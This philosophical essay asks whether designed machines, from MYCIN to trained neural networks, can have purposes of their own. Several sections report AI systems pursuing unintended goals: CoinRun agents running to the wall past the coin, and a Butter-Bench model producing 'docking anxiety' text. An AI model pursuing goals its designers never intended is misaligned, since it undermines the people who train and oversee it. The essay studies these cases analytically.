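# Whether designed AI systems can have purposes of their own

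## What it would mean for a machine to have a purpose of its own

Many machines pursue goals. A thermostat keeps a room warm, a chess program plays for checkmate, and a robot vacuum covers a floor. In each case somebody outside the machine wanted the result. Since the 1960s, critics of artificial intelligence have argued that this is true of every program, including neural networks (programs whose behaviour comes from numerical settings that a training procedure adjusts). On their view, none of these systems needs or wants anything, and a real mind has to grow out of the needs of a living thing. The dispute is about what would make a purpose the system's own, and whether anything people design could have such a purpose.

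When a cleaning robot's battery runs low and it stops work to drive back to its dock, we can ask whether the robot needs charge or its owners need it charged. *Obstacle-Aware Autonomous Coverage and Navigation for Outdoor Robots* (Gargani et al., 2026) describes a robot whose supervising program interrupts its coverage of the ground once the battery falls below a threshold. The robot drives to a fixed spot in front of the dock, lines itself up with a marker by camera, and treats a change in its power state as the sign that it has docked. The paper calls the return to charge part of the mission logic. On that description, the owners need the robot charged, because charging is one step in covering the ground. Still, the robot stops working without charge and goes to get it, which from a distance looks much like an animal walking to a water hole.

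Andon Labs, a company, put large language models in charge of a small wheeled robot. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) reports that during early development, the battery was running down and the dock malfunctioned. The model in charge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, filled pages with mock diagnoses of "docking anxiety" and separation from the charger. Each round of the log opens with a user's instruction to redock, so the goal came from outside the model, even though the output reads as if the model wanted to recharge. The model also had nothing to lose if the battery ran out, because the battery powered the robot and the model ran on servers elsewhere. Newer models did not respond this way; Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capitals and emojis after each failed attempt.

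### Needs, desires and objectives

Part of the trouble is the word "need", which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished from wanting in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). She wrote that machinery needs oil in that it runs badly without oil, and a plant needs a certain environment in that it will not flourish elsewhere. Neither claim is about what anyone wants, so even someone who hopes the plant will die can agree about what it needs. In people, the two are loosely connected. A person can fail to want something he judges he needs, but he could not go through life never wanting any of the things he judges he needs.

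A need, here, is a condition that must hold for a system to keep existing or keep working as the thing it is. A desire is a state that moves a system towards an outcome and represents that outcome as good for the system. An objective is an explicit criterion for scoring a machine's output, such as a written goal, a loss (a measure of error that training reduces) or a reward (a number that training increases).

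By these definitions the robot needs charge, in the way that machinery needs oil. It also has an objective, which includes keeping the battery above the threshold. But it has nothing that counts charge as good for the robot. If an engineer raised the threshold to 95 per cent, the robot would keep returning to its dock all day, though its needs would be the same as before. Its behaviour serves its need only because an engineer connected the two.

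A purpose is intrinsic if a system has it because of what the system is and does. It is derived if the system has it only because a designer or user gave it one. A rough way to tell them apart is to keep asking why the system does what it does. In *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton question The Painting Fool, a program that paints portraits, as if it could answer truthfully. Asked why it painted a portrait a certain way, it would say that a newspaper article set the mood it was simulating. Asked why it was reading a newspaper, it would say that its programmer told it to, so that it would have a backstory and appear more creative. The second answer therefore depends on the programmer's purpose. Similarly, a cleaning robot charges its battery so that it can clean the floor, and it cleans the floor because people like it clean. But when a plant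 sends its roots deeper in a drought, the explanation ends with the plant itself, because it would soon die without water.

Moving the objective further inside the machine does not obviously give the machine a purpose of its own. Guckelsberger and colleagues discuss a society of simple robots whose built-in measure of curiosity makes them seek out tunes that are neither too similar to those they have heard nor too different. The robots find their own tunes, and they compose new ones when the available tunes are dull. But the formula for curiosity gives no reason why such a robot should be curious at all rather than hide in a dark room.

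We can ask the same series of questions about people. If we keep asking why someone wants to eat, the explanation reaches evolution after a few steps, and she did not choose that either. The main accounts of purpose disagree about where the series may properly stop.

### Interpretation, history and organisation

On the most permissive account, a system has purposes if interpreting it as having them successfully predicts what it does. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the intentional stance, in which we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. He contrasts this with the physical stance, which predicts from a thing's material and the laws of physics, and with the design stance, which lets anyone predict when an alarm clock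 will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance works on people, even on clams, and on a chess computer, which leaves your knight alone because taking it would lead to the loss of a rook. Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense, with nothing further required. By that standard, the cleaning robot wants to recharge, to at least a small degree.

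The intentional stance can be applied to too many things. A lectern behaves just as it would if it wanted above all to stay where it is. Dennett excludes the lectern because the stance gives us no predictions we did not already have. But an engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need the stance to predict what it will do, and Robert Nozick suggested that sufficiently clever Martians could predict people without it, particle by particle. Whether something has goals would then seem to depend on who is observing it. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. There are countless physically different ways to order 500 shares of General Motors, all with much the same effect on the market, and only someone who recognises them as orders can see what they have in common.

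Dennett also grants that a bare thermostat has very thin beliefs, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank. As a system's senses and actions grow richer, the same mechanism would work in fewer other settings. This is a good defence of the view that goals are real, but it leaves open whose goals they are. A robot that navigated just as cleverly to a dock that charged somebody's phone would meet the same standard for having goals. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on AI safety, recommends debating how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent, rather than whether it is one. That may be enough for predicting what the system will do, but it does not settle whether the goals are the system's own.

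A historical account instead holds that a thing is for whatever effect explains why it is there. *Function and Teleology* uses two standard examples. Manufacturers fit windscreen wipers to cars because wipers clear water, and creatures with hearts exist today because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped blood. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits a 1973 article by Larry Wright with turning the whole debate in this direction.

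Training is also a kind of history. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that training can make a system an agent, but only if it is reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs according to what they lead to over a whole episode. On this account, supervised learning, which uses examples of correct answers, does not make a system an agent.

This account has trouble with new things. *Rethinking Biological Functions* points out that, on the strict version, a new trait that helps a bacterium survive from the day it appears has no function until selection has worked on it for generations. A newly invented gadget is in a similar position. The robot's docking routine avoids this problem only because its history comes from the engineers who put it there, as the wipers' history comes from the car maker.

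On the third account, whether a thing has a purpose of its own depends on how it is organized now, not on its history or an observer. This account comes from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790), which calls an organism a natural purpose and sets two conditions for being one. First, the parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole. A watch meets this condition, because a watch wheel makes no sense except as part of a watch. Second, the parts must produce one another, so that each exists by means of the others as well as for their sake. A watch fails this condition, because one wheel moves another without making it, and a watch that loses a wheel does not grow a replacement. A tree meets both conditions. It turns raw material into its own substance, and it produces leaves that support it in turn, so stripping them off repeatedly will kill it.

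The cleaning robot falls somewhere in between. Its wheels carry the battery to the dock and the battery turns the wheels, so each keeps the other going. This loop keeps the battery charged, but it doesn't make or repair the robot's parts, so a worn wheel stays worn until somebody replaces it.

Kant would not say that trees really have purposes. He held the concept of a natural purpose to be merely "regulative", meaning that it guides our study of organisms by a distant analogy with our own purposive action, without establishing what organisms are. He also thought nobody could prove that mechanism is incapable of producing them. The concept may not even be coherent. Kant defines a purpose as something produced from a concept of it, as a house is produced from a plan, but a natural thing comes about without a plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and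 Teleology*, regarding the tree only *as if* someone had designed it does not solve the problem, because it remains unclear in what respect the tree then resembles an artifact. Later theorists revived the idea as autopoiesis, a system's continual production of its own parts. They take the purposes of organisms to be real, so they need an argument that Kant thought nobody could give.

### Purpose without need, intelligence without need

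Critics who tie minds to living things mostly appeal to how living things are organised, since a thing that has to keep remaking itself has something to lose. They often make two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that only things with needs can have purposes of their own. The second is that only things with needs can become generally intelligent, meaning able to cope with an open-ended range of problems.

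Francis Heylighen, who works on self-organisation and evolution, holds roughly that purpose requires need but intelligence does not. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) credits large language models with remarkable intelligence and with answers that readers can hardly tell from those of a broadly expert human, but he denies that the models have any intrinsic values. He calls them "allotelic", meaning that whatever goals they form are subordinate to a goal that a user supplied. If he is right, a machine might solve every problem that anyone brought to it and still have no purpose of its own.

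Suppose a chess computer has the goal of winning as fully as anything has a goal, because the intentional stance predicts its play so well. It then has a purpose without a need, since losing does it no harm. Such machines might still never get far beyond chess. An agent in an open world has to pick out the few facts that matter from the many that don't, and perhaps only a creature with something at stake can do that.

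Claims about a machine's intelligence and claims about its purpose need different evidence. In *Butter-Bench*, the best language model of 2025 completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people steering the same robot averaged 95 per cent. A critic could have cited that gap as modest support for the claim about intelligence, and a later model that closed the gap would count against that claim, but neither result would show whether the model had a purpose.

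### Four questions for any mechanism

Rules, training and self-maintenance are very different ways of getting a machine to pursue something. Four questions make them comparable:

- Where does the standard of success come from?
- What does failure cost the system?
- Can the system revise its goals, or add to them?
- Does it act when nobody asks?

For the cleaning robot, the standard comes from the engineer who chose the threshold and the owner who wants a clean floor. If the robot fails, it loses some working time. A flat battery leaves it undamaged, and charging restores it exactly as it was, whereas a tree that goes too long without water dies. The robot also cannot revise its threshold. A more capable machine might add its own steps toward an assigned end, but these would be instrumental goals, pursued only because they serve that end. To revise its purpose in the sense that matters here,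 the machine would have to change the end itself.

Yet the robot does act without being asked whenever its battery runs low, which is a problem for one of Heylighen's arguments. He writes that if the power to a data centre failed, the AI would just stop and do nothing to restore it. The cleaning robot does restore its own power, but few people would credit it with more purpose than a language model. Acting to keep itself running therefore cannot be enough to give a machine a purpose of its own.

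His description also fits less well when a language model is running a robot. In one *Butter-Bench* exchange about an open laptop in an office, GPT-5 added unprompted that it would wait two minutes and then go to the dock to recharge. Andon Labs had given the model a docking tool and a battery reading, and its standing instructions told it, when it ran out of tasks, to put itself in the best position to help in future. The apparent initiative therefore probably traces back to those instructions.

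### Why critics count training as design

Critics usually target top-down design, which means building a system by specifying in advance what it should achieve. Hand-written rules are the obvious case. Critics also include neural networks, because the makers choose the objective and the training procedure adjusts the network's settings to do better on it. They hold this view even though nobody writes those settings and the makers often cannot explain them. Guckelsberger and colleagues make a similar complaint about robots that judge their own actions, because the formula for judging may express values that somebody else assigned even though it is inside the robot. Heylighen sees users' demands as the selective pressure on AI systems, so what survives is whatever people find useful.

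Showing that someone chose a network's training objective does not show that the network has the same goals as that person. The objective determines how the network's outputs are scored, but many different inner workings could earn the same score, so the trained network might pursue something its makers never specified. This objection is weakest when a programmer wrote the goal itself into the system.

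## Goals written as rules in problem solvers and expert systems

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, a program meant to work on any puzzle that someone could describe to it in the right form. The description had to include the goal state, terms for describing other states, and a list of operators. Each operator was an action that changed one state into another and had conditions for its use. The program then used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference, and looked for an operator that reduced differences of that kind. If the operator's conditions did not yet hold, the program made meeting them a new goal and repeated the comparison with that goal.

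One of the program's puzzles concerned a monkey in a room with a box and some bananas hanging out of reach. The goal is for the monkey to have the bananas. It can grasp them only from on top of the box, which is in the wrong place, so moving the box becomes a goal, and so does walking over to it. Each step in the resulting plan serves the goal above it. A real monkey would want the bananas because it was hungry. The program didn't need hunger, and if the goal description had been to hang the bananas back up, it would have searched just as thoroughly for a way to do that.

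### Asking MYCIN why

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules obtained from human specialists. Researchers at Stanford built it in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections. It used backward chaining, which starts from a question and finds the rules whose conclusions could help answer it. Each rule has conditions, and any condition not yet confirmed becomes a further question with rules of its own. When no rule could answer a question, MYCIN prompted the doctor for the answer.

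*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes how the program recorded its goals as a tree, with a rule linking each goal to the one above. A doctor who wondered why the program had asked a question could type WHY to see the next goal up and the rule that led to it.

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* includes a consultation about a patient with meningitis in which the doctor asks WHY three times. MYCIN has asked whether the patient is a compromised host, someone with weakened defences against infection. The reply to the first WHY shows that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. The second reply shows that this matters because a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not been taking corticosteroids. The third shows a rule that gives some weight to *E. coli* and two other bacteria as causes of the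 infection in patients who take steroids. The doctor then answers no to the original question, and MYCIN concludes that the patient has not had steroids.

The printed example ends there, but a doctor could have kept asking WHY. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of this side of the project, repeated WHYs led up the entire chain to the topmost goal. MYCIN's goal of identifying the organism served the goal of recommending a treatment. Clancey explains that the program translated WHY as a question about which rule the current goal appears in and what that rule concludes about. The topmost goal served no further rule, so there was nothing more to display. Programmers had written that goal into the program because doctors wanted advice.

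Some of the reasons for individual rules were also missing. One rule told MYCIN not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey explains that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but neither fact was in the program. Each conclusion also carried a certainty factor, which *Details of the Consultation System* defines as a number from −1 to +1 that modifies the strength of an inference. Clancey points out that these factors often mixed the strength of the evidence with how important it was to consider a diagnosis. The doctors had taken into account what a patient stood to lose, but the program contained only the resulting number. Clancey later recalled labelling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", then deciding that they were the builders' representations of what three doctors knew.

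*Artefacts*, a discussion of AI and the philosophy of mind, uses the same kind of chain to distinguish goals of output from goals of satisfaction. An expert system's explanations end with producing the answer that somebody requested. A doctor asking the same diagnostic questions might also want to ease suffering, or find the case fascinating. The text doesn't attribute this difference to the program being an artefact. A human being synthesised from ordinary living cells would also be an artefact, but would presumably have purposes and pains like anyone else's. So the more specific problem with MYCIN is that a wrong answer could kill the patient without any consequence for the program, and that no consultation could alter its topmost goal.

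### Neisser's objection and Simon's reply

The psychologist Ulric Neisser had criticized programs of this sort in 1963, ten years before the first journal article on MYCIN. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) quotes three features of human thinking that Neisser found missing from both existing and contemplated programs. Neisser argued that human thinking takes place within a cumulative process of growth and contributes to it, that it begins in a close association with feelings which is never entirely lost, and that almost everything people do serves several motives at once.

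Simon agreed that the gaps existed. He set out to fill the second and third, leaving growth to another paper. His subject was human behaviour rather than the capabilities of computers. He assumed that the human nervous system does only a few things at a time and that a hierarchy of routines controls it. For example, a routine for walking to the 1400 block calls a routine for walking one block, which calls for a step with the left foot and then one with the right. Everything such a system does serves the routine at the top, which can make the system look single-minded. But Simon thought that existing programs already had the basic mechanisms for serving several goals, and that they looked single-minded largely because their builders had oversimplified the criteria for choosing between options.

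A system needs a criterion for stopping work on one goal before it can move to another. A routine might end because it has reached its goal, such as finding a checkmate, or because it has found a result that is good enough, such as a move that wins at least a pawn. Simon called the second case satisficing. A routine might also run out of time and take the best option so far (impatience), or try a certain set of methods without success and give up (discouragement). Other goals can wait in a queue, so when a drive such as hunger evokes a new goal in a busy organism, that goal waits until the current routine ends. Simon notes that this only works if meeting all the needs takes a small fraction of the available time and each goal arises early enough. Hunger has to begin well before starvation, and how early depends on how much food the body stores and how long it usually takes to find more.

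A single goal can also combine several motives. Simon's example is a gentleman who dresses for dinner and eats roast beef, legally obtained, with a knife and fork. We could equally describe his goal as satisfying his hunger or as dining in his dinner jacket, since his behaviour has to meet both criteria. Chess programs already combined criteria in a similar way when they weighed the safety of their pieces against control of the centre.

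Queues are too slow for emergencies, so Simon added interrupts. A process has to monitor for urgent needs almost continuously and be able to suspend the current routine. Loud or sudden events can trigger an interrupt, and so can an anxious memory or a bodily need. Each bodily drive rises with the hours of deprivation, generally faster where the body stores less. Once the drive passes a threshold, the need becomes urgent and interrupts the routine. Simon identified much of what we call emotional behaviour with this mechanism. Learning changes the mechanism, so a cyclist who at first keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road can, with practice, talk and steer at the same time.

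The cleaning robot would run quite well on this scheme. Suppose it uses one per cent of its charge each minute, takes up to 15 minutes to finish a room and needs at most 10 to reach its dock. Recharging must then join the queue before the charge falls to 25 per cent, so an engineer might set the threshold at 30. On most days the robot finishes the room and returns to its dock. If a thick rug delays it and the charge falls to 12 per cent, a second threshold makes it abandon the room at once. A filling dustbin could supply another drive that rises more slowly, and the edge of a staircase would interrupt any task. Five failed attempts to dock would trigger discouragement, and the robot would send its owner a message.

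I think this answers Neisser's point about multiple motives as far as behaviour goes, and it would be odd to insist that the robot still has only one motive. But the engineer could also add a drive that rises with the hours since the robot last played a tune. Past the threshold, the robot would stop cleaning and play one. Simon's scheme treats the tune the same way as the battery, though the robot needs only the battery. Whether drives are linked to needs is the very question in dispute for machines. Simon could take that link for granted because he was writing about organisms, which would soon die if their hunger had nothing to do with food.

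He also answered less of the point about feeling than the paper's title suggests. His theory covers how emotions change the order in which a system handles its tasks. He assumed that the feelings themselves come from the bodily arousal that follows an interruption, and said little about them.

### Dreyfus on needs and objectives

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that this approach put motives in the wrong place. The chapter on human needs in *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) begins with the obvious proposal to give the computer a list of objectives with priorities, on the grounds that people organise the world around their goals and their goals serve their needs. Dreyfus replies that explicit objectives had not been enough even for simple problem solvers, because the programmers of the early logic programs had to decide for themselves which logical operations mattered most before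 means-ends analysis could begin.

He then takes up a contrast between human values and machine objectives from Satosi Watanabe, who worked on pattern recognition. On Watanabe's view, people derive their objectives from their values and can overrule those objectives, whereas a robot's objective is final. A machine can pursue a fixed utility as well as we can, but it can never reach the source of that utility. Watanabe also argued that intelligence requires values. If every possible description counts equally, any two objects have the same number of descriptions in common, so two pencils are no more alike than a pencil and the moon. The two pencils seem more alike to us because we treat some descriptions as more important.

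Dreyfus accepts that Watanabe noticed something real but says he failed to explain it, because his argument doesn't show that a value is more than a vague objective, which a programmer could represent as a region on a scale instead of a point. Dreyfus also objects to the word "value" because it makes importance one more property of an object, like hardness or colour, and a programmer can always add a property. He thinks that what matters to us shapes the situation in which we encounter objects, and he compares this situation to a chess master's view of the board, with its areas of attraction and repulsion. Our deepest concerns, he says, lose their power over us when we turn them into items that we can inspect and choose among.

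A table of objectives therefore differs from a human concern in two ways. Its objectives must be specified in advance, while a concern becomes only as specific as the situation demands. A machine must also consult the table at set intervals to measure its progress, while a concern is present throughout. He makes the same criticism of Simon and of Walter Reitman, who had built a similar model. They treated "emotions" as interruptions from outside the problem, and so missed how emotions accompany and guide thinking.

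The criticism is fair when applied to the interrupts in Simon's theory, but less fair to the rest of it. The gentleman's wish to dine properly governs which dinners he will consider, rather than interrupting his dinner. A program could also consult its objectives at every step instead of only at intervals. Dreyfus would still say that these criteria judge options that are already given, whereas concerns determine what appears as an option. That is mainly a claim about how intelligence finds what is relevant, and it could be true even if machines had purposes of their own.

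Dreyfus also argues that when we feel a need, we don't at first know what we need. We are restless and try things until something satisfies us. He takes from the philosopher Samuel Todes the idea that this gratification is a "creative discovery". It makes the need definite, but it also hides that the need was ever indefinite, because afterwards we seem to have wanted that thing all along. Dreyfus's example is a man who falls in love. The man did not need this particular woman before he met her, but now he does, and he looks back on his earlier life as one in which she was missing. He has become a person with a different need, so the need can't have come from an inherited table. Dreyfus concludes that a digital machine cannot simulate such needs, because it exists only as a series of determinate states.

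### Could a machine's needs start out indefinite?

Ordinary hunger does little to support this argument. A newborn presumably doesn't know that it lacks milk, and finds out by being fed. We could build a robot with a signal that rises as its charge falls, and let it wander without telling it what lowers the signal. After bumping into its charging dock a few times, it could learn to go there whenever the signal rose. Its need would be indefinite at first, in that it had no particular object, but there would be a definite test of whether something met the need, namely whether it lowered the signal. Dreyfus denies that gratification involves any comparison with a determinate criterion, but in hunger the body seems to supply one, whether or not the baby knows it.

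In the case of love, at least, an indeterminate need is more than a vague objective. Someone with a vague objective starts with a range of outcomes that would count as success and narrows it by learning which of them he can have. The lover in Dreyfus's example ends up with a new standard of success, and if he had met someone else, he might now need her instead.

It isn't obvious that a computer cannot have a purpose of its own. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and afterwards won't accept a substitute. A programmer could copy this in a few lines by having a robot store the first moving thing it detects and giving it a drive to stay close to that thing. Nobody has specified what the robot will follow, and until someone switches it on there is no fact about what that will be. Dreyfus could object that the rule for forming the attachment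 is fixed, while falling in love changes a person's whole outlook. We could let the program rewrite more of its rules, but some fixed rule for rewriting them would remain. Perhaps fixed rules also govern how people's brains change with experience. Dreyfus accepts that children start with some fixed responses, and argues only that they outgrow them.

The robot gosling also shows that an indefinite goal is not necessarily a need. The robot comes to pursue a goal that its programmer never chose, but it is not harmed if the thing it follows goes away, whereas a real gosling may die if it loses its mother.

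The remaining claim is about determinate states. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had already attacked a similar step in Dreyfus's earlier papers. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accuses him of punning on "determinate". The letter *x* in a program is determinate as a symbol, though its value as a number may be undetermined. Dreyfus had also worried that a computer would go round in a circle if it had to settle each part of a situation before it could settle any other. Papert responds with the equations *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99. A program can work out that *x* is 100 and *y* is 1 without settling either unknown before the other.

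The equations have a definite solution before anyone finds it, and the lover's need did not, so the equations alone don't refute the later argument. But the distinction between a symbol and what it stands for also applies to needs. The robot gosling's memory is in an exact state before it sees anything, yet that state doesn't determine what it will follow. A person's brain is presumably also in a particular physical state just before they fall in love. If determinate states ruled out indeterminate needs, they might rule them out for humans too.

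Dreyfus seems to concede the point in a note to an earlier chapter. He grants that a computer can simulate any physical phenomenon by solving the relevant equations, and that one could simulate human behaviour indirectly by simulating the brain. Such a computer would pass only through determinate states while behaving like someone whose needs were still taking shape. This leaves the narrower claim that nobody can write human needs down in advance as a table. That seems likely enough, since people can't do this even for their own needs.

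Gratification is also something we feel, and the objections to Dreyfus don't show that a machine feels it. Papert said he would not discuss whether computers experience indeterminacy, but he compared doubting that a determinate process could produce such an experience to asking how small neural activity produces an experience of largeness. His comparison counters one bad argument against computers having such experiences, but it gives no reason to think they do have them. A falling drive signal can explain why a robot stops looking for its dock, but it doesn't show that charge seems good to the robot, as a desire in the full sense would require.

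Dreyfus aimed his argument at programs that start with adult abilities already written in. He also asked whether a computer could begin as a child does, with a few fixed responses, and become intelligent by learning. He doubted it, because learning seemed to him to require the same abilities as mature thought, but he admitted that the question went beyond the psychology and computing techniques of 1972.

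## Goals acquired by training in neural networks

A neural network can come to pursue a goal that nobody wrote into it. Training gives it that goal by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Dreyfus asked whether a computer could learn as a child does instead of starting with a table of objectives, and training is at least a step in that direction. Training also makes it harder to say whose goal the network is pursuing.

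### How a reward changes a network

A simple example is a tiny network that moves a character left or right in a video game. Touching a coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The network has two inputs. The coin input is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The wall input is 2 if the wall at the end of the level is to the right, a larger number because the wall fills more of the screen. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a total, *s*. It moves the character right with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), which is a half when *s* is 0 and approaches 1 as *s* grows.

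Both weights start at 0, so *p* is 0.5. Suppose the coin and the wall are both on the right, and the network happens to move right and gets the coin. A standard rule in reinforcement learning then changes each weight by

learning rate × reward × (1 − *p*) × input

where the learning rate is a small number that the engineers choose. If it is 0.02, the coin's weight rises by 0.02 × 10 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, and the wall's weight rises by 0.02 × 10 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2. When the same scene comes up again, *s* is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5, and *p* is about 0.62. If the network had moved left and found nothing, the reward would have been 0 and the weights would have stayed the same.

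The network never receives the 10 points. The game works out the reward, the training program uses it to calculate the changes, and the only effect on the network is that two numbers go up. After training, engineers normally fix the weights and stop computing rewards, and the network goes on moving right exactly as before. A dog that does tricks for biscuits will usually give up some time after the biscuits stop, but once the network's weights are fixed, nothing in it depends on whether rewards are still being computed. Some systems do keep learning in use, or take the reward as an input, though people don't normally use language models that way.

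A large language model has billions of weights, and its training starts with predicting the next word (or piece of a word) in text that people have written. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If that word was "water" and the network gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Backpropagation works backwards from the output to find how each weight affected the loss, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If "water" gets 0.25 next time, the loss falls to 1.39.

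A model with only this training continues whatever text it gets. It may follow a question with five more questions if such a page would usually continue that way. To turn it into an assistant, developers collect judgements, from people or from other models, about which of two replies is better. In one common method, they train a second network to predict these judgements and use its score as the reward. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the second network and adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Heylighen points out that human feedback alone could never teach a model most of what it knows, because people would have to approve or reject far too many outputs.

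The standard of success comes from the people who wrote the training text or judged the model's replies. They are no longer involved when a user asks a question, and a bad answer has no consequences for the model.

### Coins, walls and the same type of thing

Hubert Dreyfus returned to learning in 1988 in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, written with Stuart Dreyfus, a professor of industrial engineering. They were more hopeful about networks than about rule-based programs, because a network does not need a theory of its subject, but they worried about generalisation. After learning from examples, a network has to treat new inputs of the same type in the same way, and the designer has one definition of "the same type" in mind. When the network does something unexpected, we could say that it has failed to generalise, or equally that it was following a different definition all along,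 which the new case has revealed.

The tiny network shows how this can happen. Suppose the coin and the wall are on the same side in every training level. The two weights then grow together, with the wall's always twice the coin's. When the coin's weight is 1 and the wall's is 2, *s* is 5 and the network moves right 99 per cent of the time. If we then move the coin to the left, *s* is −1 + 4 = 3, and the network still moves right, away from the coin, 95 per cent of the time, even though only the coin ever earned a reward.

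Researchers found the same behaviour in much larger networks. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the character dodges enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, agents could still run skilfully to the end but miss the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin in the middle of the level, and the agent typically ignored it.

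The designers wanted the coin and rewarded only the coin, but they got an agent that made for the wall. This is a good reply to critics who treat a trained network's goal as simply the designer's. The designers could correct the error. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, training with coins spread over the last 20 per cent of the level was enough to produce an agent that found coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that kept learning in the new levels and generalised to the coin without any information about rewards there. But in each case the researchers already knew that coins mattered and walls didn't, the kind of knowledge Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought designers were supplying.

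The lack of a designer who gave the agent the goal of reaching the wall does not make that goal the agent's own. A car with a misaligned wheel pulls to the left, and nobody gave it that tendency either. The agent has a better claim than the car to having its own goal, because it gets past obstacles on the way, and we can predict it well by treating it as wanting to reach the end. Still, reaching the end does nothing for the agent, so a goal that isn't the designer's may not be the agent's own in any stronger sense.

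Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued in 1988 that a network could learn humanlike associations from its own experience only if it shared our sense of what is appropriate. They concluded that it would have to share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that could get hurt. Language models pose a problem for this argument, since they sort new cases much as people do across a huge range of subjects without having such a body. Heylighen's explanation is that people's values guide what they write, so a network that learns to predict their writing also learns what they find relevant. The 1988 argument, as worded, allows for this, because it contrasts learning from one's own experience with being taught. A language model learns from a record of other people's experience, and it may benefit from their needs without having any itself. If so, a system can be intelligent without needs of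 its own, at least on subjects that people have written a lot about, but this doesn't settle whether it can have purposes.

### Acquired preferences and inherent values

Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, meaning criteria by which a chooser consistently favours some options over others. He accepts that a language model has such preferences. It favours a useful answer over an irrelevant one, and will almost certainly not complete "Killing innocent people is" with "OK". But he calls these preferences acquired and denies that they are inherent values, which in an organism grow out of the drive to keep itself going. He therefore thinks the models are allotelic, meaning that their goals are always subordinate to someone else's.

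He supports the distinction by noting that the models do nothing between inputs and that their weights do not change in use. A model may write that a message makes it feel anxious, but nothing in its internal functioning has changed, and deleting the text of the conversation removes the only trace. A person who gets bad news, by contrast, has different hormone levels and tenser muscles for some time afterwards.

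These facts don't establish as much as he wants. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to learn anything new and still want lunch. Someone under a general anaesthetic still wants her children to do well, in that she will act on that wish when she wakes up. The preferences can't be ruled out for being acquired either, because a preference that comes from someone else can become one's own, as when a woman learns to love chess from her grandfather.

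Heylighen could answer that chess gave her a new way to satisfy drives she already had, such as a drive for company, and that a language model has no drives for its preferences to satisfy. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the model's lack of drives, which will not persuade someone who doubts that purpose requires need.

### Philosophers who think learning is enough

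Butlin holds that a history of reinforcement learning can make a system an agent, whether or not it has needs. Training a model to predict the next word would not count as such a history, but training it on rewards from human feedback might.

CoinRun is a hard case for the view that an agent's training history determines its goals. Running to the right was reinforced in training because it led to coins, so on this view the behaviour is for getting coins. Yet anyone watching the agent run past a coin would say it was trying to reach the wall. A defender could reply that a frog snapping at a lead pellet is still trying to catch a fly, and that the agent is likewise failing at its real goal. This reply is consistent, but it makes the real goal whatever the designers rewarded. The more closely the view ties an agent's goal to its reward, the more that goal seems to belong to the designers.

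*AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews the main philosophical theories of belief and desire and concludes that almost all of them allow language agents to have both. A language agent is a language model with memory, tools and a loop that lets it act repeatedly. According to dispositionalism, for example, having a desire means having suitable dispositions across many actual and possible situations. Some versions include dispositions to have conscious experiences, and those that don't are much easier for a machine to satisfy.

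The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's formula for belief illustrates dispositionalism. It says that people who believe something tend to act in ways that would get them what they want if this belief and all their others were true. The formula takes desires for granted, so we can't use it to determine whether a machine has any. Dispositionalism does at least make the testable claim that a model that desires something should favour it across many different situations and act to bring it about.

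### Measuring what language models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the choices of 23 language models fitted together. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, varying the order. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, in the form of a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

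P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If a parrot has a mean of 1.0, a kayak has a mean of 0.4 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 73 per cent of the time.

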